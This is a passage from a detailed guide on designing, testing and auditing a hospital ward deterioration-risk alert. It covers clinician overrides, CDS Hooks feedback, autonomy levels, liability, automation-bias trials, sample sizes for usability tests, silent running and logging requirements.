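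A second signature is worth the delay when a mistaken override could cause serious harm and a colleague can judge the case quickly. For example, a pharmacist could check a prescription that overrides a severe allergy warning before dispensing the drug. The ward score should not require a second signature, because if a nurse had to find a physician before closing a false alert, it would often be quicker to follow the alert.

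Escalation should depend on the patient's condition and on whether anyone has responded. If nobody answers an alert for a score above 0.25 within 15 minutes, it could go to the charge nurse, and then to the hospital's emergency team if the score keeps rising. An alert that a nurse dismisses after seeing the patient should not escalate in the same way.

### What CDS Hooks reports back

Under CDS Hooks, the company can attach a list of override reasons to each card. HL7 recommends that the host show them when a clinician dismisses the card, and the host may add reasons of its own. The host can then send the company a feedback message with the card's identifier, the time and one of two outcomes, "accepted" or "overridden". Feedback on an override can include a coded reason, a typed comment, both or neither.

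The two outcomes fit the five kinds of override poorly:

| What happens | What the company receives |
|---|---|
| A clinician accepts a suggestion | "Accepted", with the suggestion's identifier |
| A clinician accepts it and then edits the order | The same message, without the edit |
| A clinician dismisses the card | "Overridden", perhaps with a reason |
| A clinician dismisses it and orders something else | The same message; the alternative appears only if somebody types it |
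| Nobody touches the card | Nothing |
| A clinician reverses the order an hour later | No outcome exists for this |
| The hospital suspends the tool | No outcome exists for this |

In 2021, a developer asked for a field showing what the user chose after accepting a broad suggestion (Strickland, 2021, *AcceptedSuggestion Enhancement Request*). HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback*, part of the draft version 3.0, still allows only the same two outcomes.

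A host can report "accepted" only if the clinician accepted a specific suggestion. If the ward score's card contains only the text "Reassess now", a nurse has nothing to accept. If she reads it, closes it and goes straight to the bedside, the company's data will show an override. The card could avoid this by offering a suggestion that matches what she does, such as an order for repeat observations.

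The company also cannot run the escalation timer on feedback alone, because its server receives nothing when nobody interacts with a card. The timer has to run in the host system or the hospital's messaging software, which can detect whether anyone has responded.

Version 2.0.1 has no standard list of reasons. HL7's *Artifacts Summary* for the 3.0 draft includes one, and HL7's *ValueSet non adherence reason clinical* contains a shorter trial version for use at the point of care. Shared codes would let a hospital compare two companies' tools. The codes would still lose detail, since a general code for "contraindication" does not show that the patient had a bleeding stomach ulcer.

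### From refusing advice to stopping an action

The autonomy scale by Liu and Liu, mentioned earlier, runs from A0 to A4. The table applies it to the ward score.

| Level | Ward-score version | What an override does |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Shows a chart of recent scores | The nurse disregards the information |
| A1, advisory decision support | Advises "Reassess now" | The nurse refuses the advice |
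| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an order for a nurse to release | The nurse edits the order or leaves it unreleased |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Places the order itself within set limits | Somebody stops or reverses the order |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Adjusts a patient's monitoring over several days | Somebody suspends the tool or narrows its permissions |

Liu and Liu draw one boundary between A1 and A2, where the software begins to prepare actions for a person to authorise, and another between A2 and A3, where it can act without a person authorising each case.

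Crossing the second boundary, from A2 to A3, changes what happens when a physician does nothing. If the physician is busy with another patient, an order waits at A2 but goes ahead at A3 unless the physician notices it in time to stop it. An override button that worked well at A2 may be useless at A3 unless the software also announces each action and leaves time to intervene. A nurse interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* welcomed the idea of automatic coordination but would still want to know what the system had done.

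The same model can work at three of these levels through CDS Hooks. Text on a card is advice (A1), a suggestion can contain a prepared order (A2), and a system action is a request for the host to make a change without showing it on a card (A3). The hospital should name the permitted actions in its agreement with both companies, so that nobody can move the tool from A1 to A3 through a software update.

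Suggestions also limit editing, because selecting one selects every action in it. If one suggestion stops a drug and orders a blood test, a clinician who wants only the test has to reject both actions, or accept both and then restart the drug. Offering the two actions as separate suggestions avoids this. An undo function must restore the stopped drug as well as cancel the test.

The case for crossing the second boundary is that staff are scarce and many cases are routine. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) argues that AI tools should go beyond their usual, purely supportive role. UpDoc, a system that the FDA cleared in 2025, gives insulin doses to adults with type 2 diabetes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, clinicians set its targets and limits, and it may withhold advice or send the patient for help.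 The clinician's main override is therefore to change the limits.

In other designs, no clinician sees the case. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a prostate-scan workflow in which the AI's result becomes the final diagnosis when the AI is confident that there is no significant cancer. Radiologists cannot override these results because the scans never reach their reading list. The hospital would have to create other ways for radiologists to check them, such as reading scans on request and reviewing a random sample.

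Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can read chest X-rays in places without trained readers. They report that patients have no formal way to ask a clinician to check the result. They want human override to be a structural requirement, but where the nearest radiologist is hours away, meeting it takes staff and travel as well as software. Having no override can harm other people as well as the patient, because a missed infection can spread.

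*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* suggests deciding task by task which actions may run automatically, which need confirmation and which someone must escalate. Finding a missing blood test, for example, could run automatically. Level numbers alone are a weak basis for these decisions. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also places the shift to delegated execution at its Level 3, but its authors say it still needs empirical validation, and Liu and Liu call for tests of whether different people classify the same tool the same way.

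### What makes a confirmation real

A physician with 40 prepared orders to confirm in 20 minutes has 30 seconds for each. If the software has already ticked them all, one click may confirm the whole list. The record will then contain 40 authorisations, but perhaps none that is explicit, informed and case-specific, as Liu and Liu require.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that oversight means most before high-consequence or irreversible actions, and least as a nominal final review. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* likewise considers a simple requirement for a human in the loop insufficient and asks for minimum conditions for meaningful control. For orders that the ward tool prepares, those conditions could be:

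- The order starts unselected, and the clinician confirms it for one patient at a time.
- The same screen shows the drug or test, the dose, the reason and any missing data that could change the decision.
- The software checks for new results when the clinician confirms and withdraws the order if they no longer support it.
- Refusing takes no more steps than confirming, and the clinician can edit without starting again.
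- The hospital limits how many orders one person has to confirm per hour.

The third condition matters because HL7 lists advice based on outdated patient data among the safety risks of CDS Hooks. For example, a potassium order that was right at 09:00 may be dangerous by 11:00, after a new blood result.

A hospital can test whether a confirmation step catches errors by planting wrong orders in a simulation and counting how many of them clinicians release. If clinicians release most of them, another "Are you sure?" box is unlikely to help. Preparing fewer orders or giving clinicians more time to review them would be better.

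### Liability and pressure at work

Clinicians who override AI may worry about being sued if they turn out to be wrong, and experiments with mock jurors suggest that the worry is reasonable. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked US adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice before a patient was harmed. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced the physician's risk of liability. Rejecting advice to give non-standard care did not similarly reduce it.

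Michael Bernstein and colleagues found a related effect in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). Participants were more likely to side with the patient when the AI had flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed than when the AI had missed it too. Participants judged short scenarios individually, without a trial or jury discussion, so the results are better evidence of how people assign blame than of how courts will rule.

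English law gives clinicians more room to disagree with the software. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a doctor does not breach the duty of care merely by declining to follow a machine that outperforms the average physician. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logical. But a departure from established guidelines invites scrutiny, and a court may infer negligence if the doctor does not explain it. If the hospital writes the ward score into its deterioration protocol, a doctor who ignores an alert could also be departing from the protocol.

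A brief reason can therefore protect the clinician as well as the patient. A note such as "Reading repeated, rate 16" is better evidence than a pop-up closed without a reason. Berz also argues that courts may draw adverse inferences when a party fails to preserve information under its control. The hospital should keep the message exactly as the nurse saw it, along with the share of alerts that were correct at the time. Without that figure, a court might assume that she ignored a highly reliable warning.

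Pressure can also come from the employer. The Wall Street Journal's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023) describes a cancer nurse in California who believed a sepsis alert was wrong. She needed a doctor's approval to override it and feared discipline if she was mistaken, so she drew the patient's blood. Ranking staff by how many alerts they clear, as Penda did for coaching, can create similar pressure without any formal rule.

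In October 2026 the American Medical Association published a non-binding framework for AI that performs clinical functions. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the framework assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. On that principle, a hospital that makes it hard for nurses to override alerts should bear more of the responsibility when a nurse follows a wrong one.

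Legal protection for clinicians who override AI depends on where they work, and US states in particular are still debating new rules for clinical AI. The hospital should check the current law before launch, but it can go further in its own policy. It can promise not to discipline anyone for a good-faith override, state that following an alert does not excuse ignoring obvious contrary evidence, and keep override counts out of individual performance reviews.

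### Training a model on overrides

Overrides show where experts disagree with a model, so they could be used to train it. Singh and colleagues propose doing this for chronic disease care. They would record whether the clinician accepted, modified or rejected each recommendation, what the clinician did instead and what later happened to the patient. A modification is especially informative because it includes the clinician's preferred alternative.

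They divide overrides into five types by cause, since each calls for a different response:

| Cause | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has stopped taking a drug, and the record does not show it | The information the model receives |
| Judgement | An experienced physician rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is high | The model's recommendations |
| Workflow | The visit is too short to discuss the change | Nothing in the model |
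| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The local rules the model takes into account |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug and refers the patient elsewhere | Support for the clinician |

Treating all five as disagreement with the recommendation could make the model worse. In Singh and colleagues' example, 35 of 50 primary care physicians decline to start a recommended heart-failure drug because they are unsure how to manage it. A model trained on their choices would learn to rate the drug as a poor option and stop recommending it, which Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. Acceptances can mislead in the same way, since a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations may not be judging them.

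One proposed remedy is to give more weight to clinicians with more skill in the relevant field. It models the probability that a clinician prefers an alternative to the recommendation as 1 / (1 + e^(−β × D)), where D is how much better the alternative really is and β rises with the clinician's skill. If D is 1, a less skilled clinician with a β of 0.4 prefers the alternative 60% of the time, and a highly skilled one with a β of 2 prefers it 88% of the time. If the alternative is worse by the same amount, they prefer it 40% and 12% of the time. The highly skilled clinician is therefore about seven times as likely to override the recommendation when the alternative is better than when it is worse, compared with 1.5 times for the less skilled clinician.

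Skill is difficult to measure. Clinicians do not label an override as a lack of confidence, so the software has to infer it from patterns. If it treats frequent disagreement as a sign of low skill, it will discount clinicians who have noticed that the model is wrong. Patient outcomes could help to distinguish these clinicians from less skilled ones, but outcomes are hard to interpret. When a nurse responds to a ward-score alert and prevents a cardiac arrest, the patient's later record can look the same as that of a patient who was never in danger.

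Singh and colleagues also let the preferred action depend on how the clinic gets paid. That may explain some overrides, but it could also train the model to recommend actions that suit the payment contract. Singh and colleagues all work for Altitude, which developed the framework, and they have not yet reported whether its predictions hold. Letting managers see the estimates of individual skill could also discourage honest overrides.

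For the ward score, it would be safer to use overrides to select cases for review. Clinicians who did not treat the patient could decide whether the alert, the override or both were reasonable, and the company could train the model on those judgements instead of on the clicks. The reviewers should also see a sample of accepted alerts, because an error that everyone accepted won't appear among the overrides. Any retrained model then needs a new validation and threshold check before it is used on the wards.

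## Writing the requirements and testing them before use

A requirement such as "clinicians can understand the output" is too vague for a developer to build or a tester to check. It doesn't specify which clinicians, which output, what they should be able to do once they understand it, or who has to fix the screen if they can't. A hospital can specify these details by filling in seven fields.

| Field | Entry for the ward score |
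|---|---|
| User | A ward nurse who has had the normal 20-minute introduction to the score |
| Situation | She opens a chart while giving out medicines and finds an alert |
| What must be visible or possible | The risk, the 24-hour period and the advice, without a click |
| Measure | Share of nurses who can explain in their own words how likely the patient is to deteriorate, and by when |
| Pass mark | 90% (illustrative) |
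| Evidence | Recorded answers from a test on the finished card, in the hospital's own record system |
| Responsible party | The company for the wording, the record vendor for the display, the hospital for the test |

Choosing the measure takes the most thought. Asking nurses whether they understood the card is easy but unreliable, because a nurse who takes "34 in 100" to mean that the patient will probably deteriorate would answer yes.

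### Ten requirements for the ward score

The table uses the same fields for the version that interrupts nurses only for scores above 0.25. The pass marks are illustrative because no published source sets them.

| Requirement | User and situation | What must be visible or possible | Measure | Pass mark | Evidence | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Display | Nurse finds an alert while giving out medicines | Risk, period and advice, without a click | Nurses who explain the risk and period correctly | 90% | Summative usability test | Company |
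| 2. Display | Nurse opens the chart of a patient who has no current score | "No score", with the reason and the time | Nurses who treat this as low risk | 0 of 59 | Summative usability test | Record vendor |
| 3. Timing | Nurse saves observations that push the score above 0.25 | An alert on the same screen | Delay after saving | Under 3 seconds for 95% of alerts | Silent running | Company and record vendor |
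| 4. Timing | A late blood result pushes the score above 0.25 while the chart is closed | A message on the assigned nurse's phone | Messages that reach the right nurse within 5 minutes | 99% | Silent running with test phones | Hospital |
| 5. Timing | Nurse works a busy 12-hour shift | At most two interruptions from the score | Shifts within that limit | 95% | Silent running | Hospital |
| 6. Explanation | Nurse gets an alert that results from a mistyped breathing rate | The breathing rate and its time of entry | Nurses who count the breaths again before calling anyone | 20 points higher than with a card that gives no reasons | Wrong-advice test | Company |
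| 7. Explanation | Nurse gets a false alert for a stable patient | Recent observations beside the alert | Nurses who ask for treatment although their reassessment is normal | At most 5 points higher than without the score | Wrong-advice test | Company and hospital |
| 8. Explanation | Nurse sees a pale, breathless patient with a low score | A note that a low score does not rule out deterioration | Nurses who fail to call for help | At most 5 points higher than without the score | Wrong-advice test | Company and hospital |
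| 9. Override | Nurse dismisses an alert after seeing the patient | Dismissal with one short reason and no second signature | Median time to dismiss | 10 seconds | Summative usability test | Record vendor |
| 10. Override | Charge nurse suspends the tool at night | A stop control, and a notice on every affected screen | Time until the last notice appears | 5 minutes | Drill in a test system | Hospital and record vendor |

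Some of these requirements conflict. The informatics team could meet requirement 5 by raising the threshold until alerts almost disappear, so the hospital should also set a minimum sensitivity. The pass marks are stricter where failure has worse consequences. An alert that is slow to dismiss wastes a few seconds, but a nurse who mistakes a missing score for a low one may not check on a deteriorating patient.

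Ordinary software tests can show that a field appears or that a server responds. Xu and colleagues tested their eye-disease website with 62 server requests and 24 browser scenarios, and they state that usability for clinicians needs a separate evaluation. Most of the requirements in the rows above also need a separate usability evaluation.

### How usability engineering works

IEC 62366-1 is the international standard for usability engineering of medical devices. It requires manufacturers to describe users and their surroundings, work out how using the device could cause harm, design the interface to prevent that harm, and test the interface. The main American guidance is the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The FDA revised it on 3 August 2026, mostly to bring its definitions closer to those in the international standards. According to Emergo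 by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's core expectations did not change.

The process starts with hazard-related use scenarios, which are sequences of events in which using the device could lead to harm. In one such scenario, the connection to the company's server fails at 03:00, and a nurse who sees no alert postpones the next observations. Checking whether the score is working is therefore a critical task, which the FDA defines as one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all.

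The FDA recommends judging these scenarios mainly by how severe the harm could be, because manufacturers can rarely estimate how often people will make a given mistake. Its preferred remedy is a design that removes the hazard, such as a status line that always shows the time of the last score. Protective measures, such as an alarm when the connection fails, rank second. Written warnings and training rank last because they depend on nurses remembering them, even when tired on a night shift.

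Formative tests are meant to find problems while the design is still easy to change. The company might give five nurses a mock-up of the card, ask them to think aloud, fix what confuses them and try again with five more. The FDA sets no minimum number of participants for these tests and allows employees to take part, although it warns that employees may know the product too well.

The summative usability test, which the FDA calls human factors validation testing, comes at the end and has stricter rules:

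- Participants come from each distinct group of users, with at least 15 per group. If nurses, physicians and charge nurses do different things with the score, the company needs at least 45 people.
- They use the final design, in realistic conditions, and perform every critical task.
- They get the same training as real users, followed by a gap of at least an hour or so, because people forget.
- They work without help and without thinking aloud.
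- Observers record mistakes and "close calls", in which someone makes a mistake but recovers in time. Interviewers then ask each participant what happened.

The company should define success for each task before the test. If nurses fail a critical task, the company has to give the FDA new data showing that its fix works, even if the fix is more training or a clearer manual.

Companies don't always have to submit such a test. The FDA's May 2026 guidance asks them to decide by considering how complex the interface is, whether similar interfaces have a history of safe use, and whether existing safeguards are adequate. In *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, Lenz (2026) warns that reviewers may still ask for the results, and says the FDA recommends keeping human-factors records whether or not a company submits them. A hospital can therefore reasonably ask for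 the test report. The hospital may also have to do its own testing of the host's part of the screen, because US certification rules are dropping summative tests for record vendors.

### Why a nurse can use the screen correctly and still go wrong

Suppose the ward score raises a false alert. The nurse notices it, reads it correctly, opens the right page and asks for the treatment the card suggests. She has completed every task on the screen without difficulty, but the patient gets a treatment he doesn't need.

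The FDA's definition of a use error fits this case poorly. A use error is an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result the user did not expect. The result must also be harmful or potentially harmful, and device failure must not be its only cause. A nurse who follows the card's wrong advice has done what the manufacturer expected, so the mistake looks like a model accuracy problem. But the people who validate the model never see how nurses respond to its errors, so both they and the usability testers might miss the problem.

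The company can fix part of this by adding a critical task that requires the user to notice when the score contradicts the patient's condition and to act on the condition instead. Following wrong advice then counts as a use error. But the test can only reveal this error if some of the outputs are wrong, and a company preparing a demonstration has little reason to include wrong ones.

Updates raise a similar difficulty because they can change a tool's errors without changing its screen. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026), a set of slides on the May 2026 guidance, gives the example of software that detects growths in the gut. Its manufacturer changes the detection algorithm but not the interface, users, training or labelling, so it can submit a short statement without new human-factors test data. That makes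 sense if the question is whether people can operate the screen. But a retrained ward score may make different mistakes, and nurses who had learned to distrust it for patients on dialysis may not recognise the new ones. The hospital should repeat the wrong-advice test when the pattern of errors changes.

### A trial with deliberate errors

A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 is a good model for such a test. Qazi, Ali and colleagues designed it to measure automation bias in physicians who used ChatGPT-4o (*Trust or Verify?*, 2025). All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate AI output critically.

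Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional reference sources. The 22 physicians in the control group had access to the original recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the registry entry for *Trust or Verify?*, the cases appeared in random order. Participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, their final choice and sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

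*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results:

| | Original recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

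The registered plan compares the groups across all six cases, three of which had no planted errors in either group. If both groups scored the same on those three, the reasoning score on the other three fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

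Both groups had AI, so the trial cannot show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have without AI. A hospital should therefore include cases without AI in its own test. The trial was also small, used written cases and made half of one group's recommendations wrong, far more than a hospital would accept in a real tool. Its results are still strong evidence that 20 hours of training does not make physicians immune to wrong advice.

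The same method can compare two designs. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians had access to recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light calculated from the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which cues helped. It may also overstate the benefit, because other models may find a planted error more easily than a natural mistake they would have made themselves.

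### Running a wrong-advice test on the ward score

1. **Choose the cases.** Clinicians select past patients whose outcome is known and agree on the right action for each. For a false alert, reassessing the patient is right, and asking for treatment despite normal findings is wrong.
2. **Choose the errors.** The best ones are mistakes that the model has actually made, including false alerts, deteriorating patients with low scores, and alerts that result from mistyped data. A nurse must be able to detect each error from information she would have on the ward, or the test measures luck.
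3. **Set the mix and order.** If half of the outputs are wrong, nurses soon become suspicious. Each nurse could work through 12 cases with the score, of which four have a wrong output, and the first few could all be correct.
4. **Add cases without the score.** Each nurse also handles four cases with no score. The team rotates the cases so that each one appears with a correct output for some nurses, with a wrong output for others, and with none for the rest.
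5. **Make the work realistic.** Nurses use a copy of the hospital's record system, with interruptions and other patients to look after. They know that the score can be wrong, as they would on the ward, but not when. The organisers explain the planted errors afterwards.
6. **Mark what nurses do.** Reviewers who don't know which output a nurse saw compare her actions with the agreed ones.
7. **Find out why.** In interviews, nurses explain what they noticed, what they checked and what persuaded them.

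Starting a test with correct outputs matters because users build up trust in a tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. A hospital should therefore report results by experience, since an average could hide what happens when a newly qualified nurse uses the tool.

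### Measuring appropriate reliance

A single figure for how often nurses agree with the score is hard to interpret, because agreement is good when the score is right and bad when it is wrong. The hospital needs separate measures:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Wrong outputs followed ÷ all wrong outputs shown |
| Under-reliance | Correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs shown |
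| Harm from wrong advice | Error rate with a wrong output − error rate in the same cases without AI |
| Benefit from correct advice | Error rate without AI − error rate in the same cases with a correct output |
| Harmful switching | Changes from a right to a wrong answer ÷ cases where the user was right at first and the output was wrong |
| Helpful switching | Changes from a wrong to a right answer ÷ cases where the user was wrong at first and the output was right |

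Both switching measures require users to record an answer before they see the output. The cautious dermatologists described under "Deciding what the screen shows" had a helpful switching rate of only 10% and a harmful switching rate of about 14%.

The measured rate of automation bias depends heavily on the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 divided by 560. But the 560 include assessments where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among assessments where the AI was wrong must have been higher.

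*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings. Pathologists adopted a harmful wrong answer from the AI in 12 of them, or 0.2% of all readings but 10% of the 120 in which the AI was wrong. With a model this accurate, a hospital would have to observe thousands of readings to learn how people respond to its mistakes, so a test needs planted errors.

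Suppose 30 nurses test each of two screens for the ward score, and each nurse sees eight correct outputs and four wrong ones:

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs followed | 216 of 240 (90%) | 234 of 240 (97.5%) |
| Wrong outputs followed | 54 of 120 (45%) | 72 of 120 (60%) |
| Right actions in the test | 282 of 360 (78%) | 282 of 360 (78%) |
| Right actions if 4% of outputs are wrong | 89% | 95% |

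The screens tie in the test only because a third of the test's outputs are wrong. At the 0.25 threshold, the ward score gives a wrong output for 39 of every 1,000 patients (19 false alerts and 20 missed alerts), or about 4%. At that rate, nurses would take the right action more often with screen B, even though it makes them more likely to follow wrong advice. Screen A would be better only if following a wrong output did more than 12 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

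Following a false alert may lead to an unnecessary blood test, while trusting a falsely low score can leave a dying patient without help. The hospital should therefore measure over-reliance separately for false alerts and missed alerts, and decide which matters more before it sees the results.

### How many users the tests need

Requirement 2 allows no failures among 59 nurses, which is a much larger group than the FDA's minimum of 15. The reason is what a perfect result can prove. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent users all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

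upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 15 users this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%. So even if all 15 nurses succeed, almost one in five nurses on the wards might still fail. To bring the bound under 5%, the hospital needs to test 59 nurses with no failures, or 93 with at most one.

A test with 15 people is still useful. The FDA wants manufacturers to analyse the results qualitatively, looking for design flaws and their causes, and 15 people will usually expose a common flaw. If a flaw affects one nurse in five, at least one of the 15 will run into it in about 96% of tests. If it affects one in 20, that falls to 54%, so a test in which nobody fails doesn't prove that failures are rare.

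It is tempting to reach 59 by giving 15 nurses four cases each. But a nurse who trusts the score too much in one case will probably do so in the next, so the 60 results are not independent. A common approximation for the effective sample size is:

effective size = n × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of nurses, m is the number of cases per nurse, and r is how strongly one nurse's results resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always the same). With 15 nurses, four cases each and an r of 0.5, the 60 results are equivalent to about 24 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 12%. If r is 1, the extra cases add no information and the bound stays at 18%. The hospital cannot estimate r from a test with no failures, so it has to take a cautious value from earlier tests.

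Repeated cases still help cover different kinds of error. But nurses may become more careful once they catch the first wrong output, so the team should also report the results for that output alone. If every nurse sees the same four wrong outputs, adding nurses makes the result more precise only for those four.

Comparisons need even more people. Suppose that, without a score, 10% of nurses fail to call for help in the situation in requirement 8. Showing that the score raises this failure rate by less than 5 percentage points would take about 450 nurses in each group. That gives the test the usual 80% chance of succeeding if the score makes no difference. Few hospitals could test that many nurses, but the company could pool results from several hospitals that use the same screen. A single hospital could at least report its own difference with a confidence interval instead of reporting only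 a pass.

### Silent running in the real record system

In silent running, the software works on live data but nobody who treats the patients sees its output. Penda did this for the comparison group in its study of AI Consult. For the ward score, the company's server would receive real requests and send back real cards, and the record system would store them without showing them. The hospital can then check:

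- sensitivity and PPV on its own patients, at each threshold it is considering
- the number of interruptions per nurse and shift, on the busiest wards as well as on average
- how often patients have no score, and which missing input is responsible
- the delay between a saved observation and a finished card
- whether each alert would have gone to the nurse who was actually looking after the patient
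- which cards the record system would have shortened or discarded.

The run has to last until it includes enough deteriorating patients to estimate sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is 60%, about 90 such patients are enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. If 50 in every 1,000 patients deteriorate, the run needs about 1,800 patients in total. A small hospital may need several months to reach that number, and should check that the model and threshold don't change during the run.

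Silent running is also the hospital's last chance to measure accuracy cleanly, because once nurses respond to alerts, a correct alert will look false whenever they prevent the deterioration it predicted. The team can use the errors it finds during the silent period in the wrong-advice test, so it makes sense to do the silent running first.

The hospital has to decide beforehand what happens if someone on the project sees a very high score for a patient who is getting no attention. One option is to analyse the data only after patients have gone home. Another is to have a clinician review the highest scores each day and contact the ward. Daily review protects patients better, but the run is then no longer completely silent. The team should record these contacts so that it can allow for them in the accuracy figures.

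### What simulation cannot reproduce

A simulation can test how nurses respond to the software, which silent running does not, but it involves no real patients. Wekenborg and colleagues warn that laboratory findings about people and AI often do not hold in clinical work, where time pressure, distractions and local routines differ. Much of the evidence on language models is even further from practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of diagnostic support used static written cases or structured tasks, not live support during a consultation.

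Nurses in a simulation know that someone is watching and may check the score more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift. They also use it for only an hour or two, whereas trust on a ward builds up over months in which the score is usually right. Both differences could make over-reliance look rarer than it is. A simulation could also make over-reliance look more common than it is, because the nurses haven't looked after the patient for three days and so lack knowledge that might help them recognise a wrong score.

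Where simulation is inadequate, the FDA recommends testing in actual use once simulated tests have shown that the design is reasonably safe. For the ward score, the hospital could start on one ward and keep its existing rules for observations and emergency calls, so that no patient depends on the score alone. An observer could watch how nurses respond to alerts, and nurses could answer one or two short questions inside the record system, as Wekenborg and colleagues suggest. The hospital cannot deliberately show wrong scores for real patients, so it can only learn from the model's own mistakes, and the most dangerous kind, a missing alert for a deteriorating patient, is rare.

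## Auditing the interface in use

Tests before launch cannot show how nurses will use the ward score a year later, after staff turnover, software updates and hundreds of alerts. Few projects seem to check how their tools are used after launch. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. Some of the hospitals may have had one that the studies did not report.

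### What the log has to contain

Suppose a patient has a cardiac arrest at 03:40, and the record shows a ward score of 0.31 at 02:10, above the 0.25 threshold. The auditor still doesn't know whether an alert appeared, what it contained or what the nurse did next. The table lists what the hospital would need to have logged.

| What to log | Example | What the auditor can then establish |
|---|---|---|
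| Model version | 4.2 | Whether a retrained model produced the score |
| Interface version, for the card and for the host's display | Card 7, record release 12 | Whether the nurse saw the screen that passed the tests |
| Threshold in force | 0.25 | Whether the score should have raised an alert |
| Inputs, with times and any filled-in values | Breathing rate 26 at 02:08, no blood results | Whether the score depended on a mistyped or missing reading |
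| Output | 0.31 | Whether the same inputs still give the same score |
| Exact message, and where it appeared | Full text, side panel | Whether the host shortened or hid anything |
| Recipient and time on screen | Ward nurse, 02:10:04 to 02:10:09 | Whether anyone had a chance to read it |
| Explanation opened or not | Not opened | Whether the reasons could have influenced her |
| Response | Closed the alert; new observations at 02:25 | Whether she reassessed the patient |
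| Reason given | "Seen, no concern" | What she recorded about her judgement |
| Later outcome | Cardiac arrest at 03:40 | Whether the alert was correct |

The log also needs an entry when no score was available, when the server failed to respond and when someone suspended the tool. Otherwise the auditor cannot tell whether a period without alerts means that no patient met the alert criteria or that the tool was not producing scores.

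Published lists of what to record tend to omit what the clinician saw on the screen. For the prostate-scan tool described earlier, Shojaei and colleagues recommend logging the AI's decisions and confidence, the model version, scanner settings, times, user actions, overrides, near misses and clinicians' notes. The record that Singh and colleagues propose for training models includes the patient's condition, the recommendation, the clinician's response and the outcome after a fixed period. It has no field for the display, so if two clinicians saw the same recommendation displayed differently, their records would not show the difference.

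The EU AI Act's six-month minimum retention period is short for these logs, because a patient may complain or sue years later. The hospital could keep the message, the response and the version numbers for as long as it keeps the patient's record. Storing the text with a reference to an archived copy of the screen takes far less space than saving a screenshot of every alert.

### What record systems keep, and the cost to staff privacy

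Health record systems generally log who opened which chart and when, partly to catch staff who look at records without a good reason. Many also log that an alert fired and which button the user pressed. Under CDS Hooks, the company learns even less, because it receives nothing when nobody interacts with the card. Logs usually lack details of the display. For example, a log may record that the host received a card but not that the card sat in a closed panel. Before relying on these logs, the hospital should trigger a test alert, export the log and see how many rows of the table it can fill in.

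The message was on screen for five seconds, which gave the nurse time to read it, but even a complete log cannot show whether she did.
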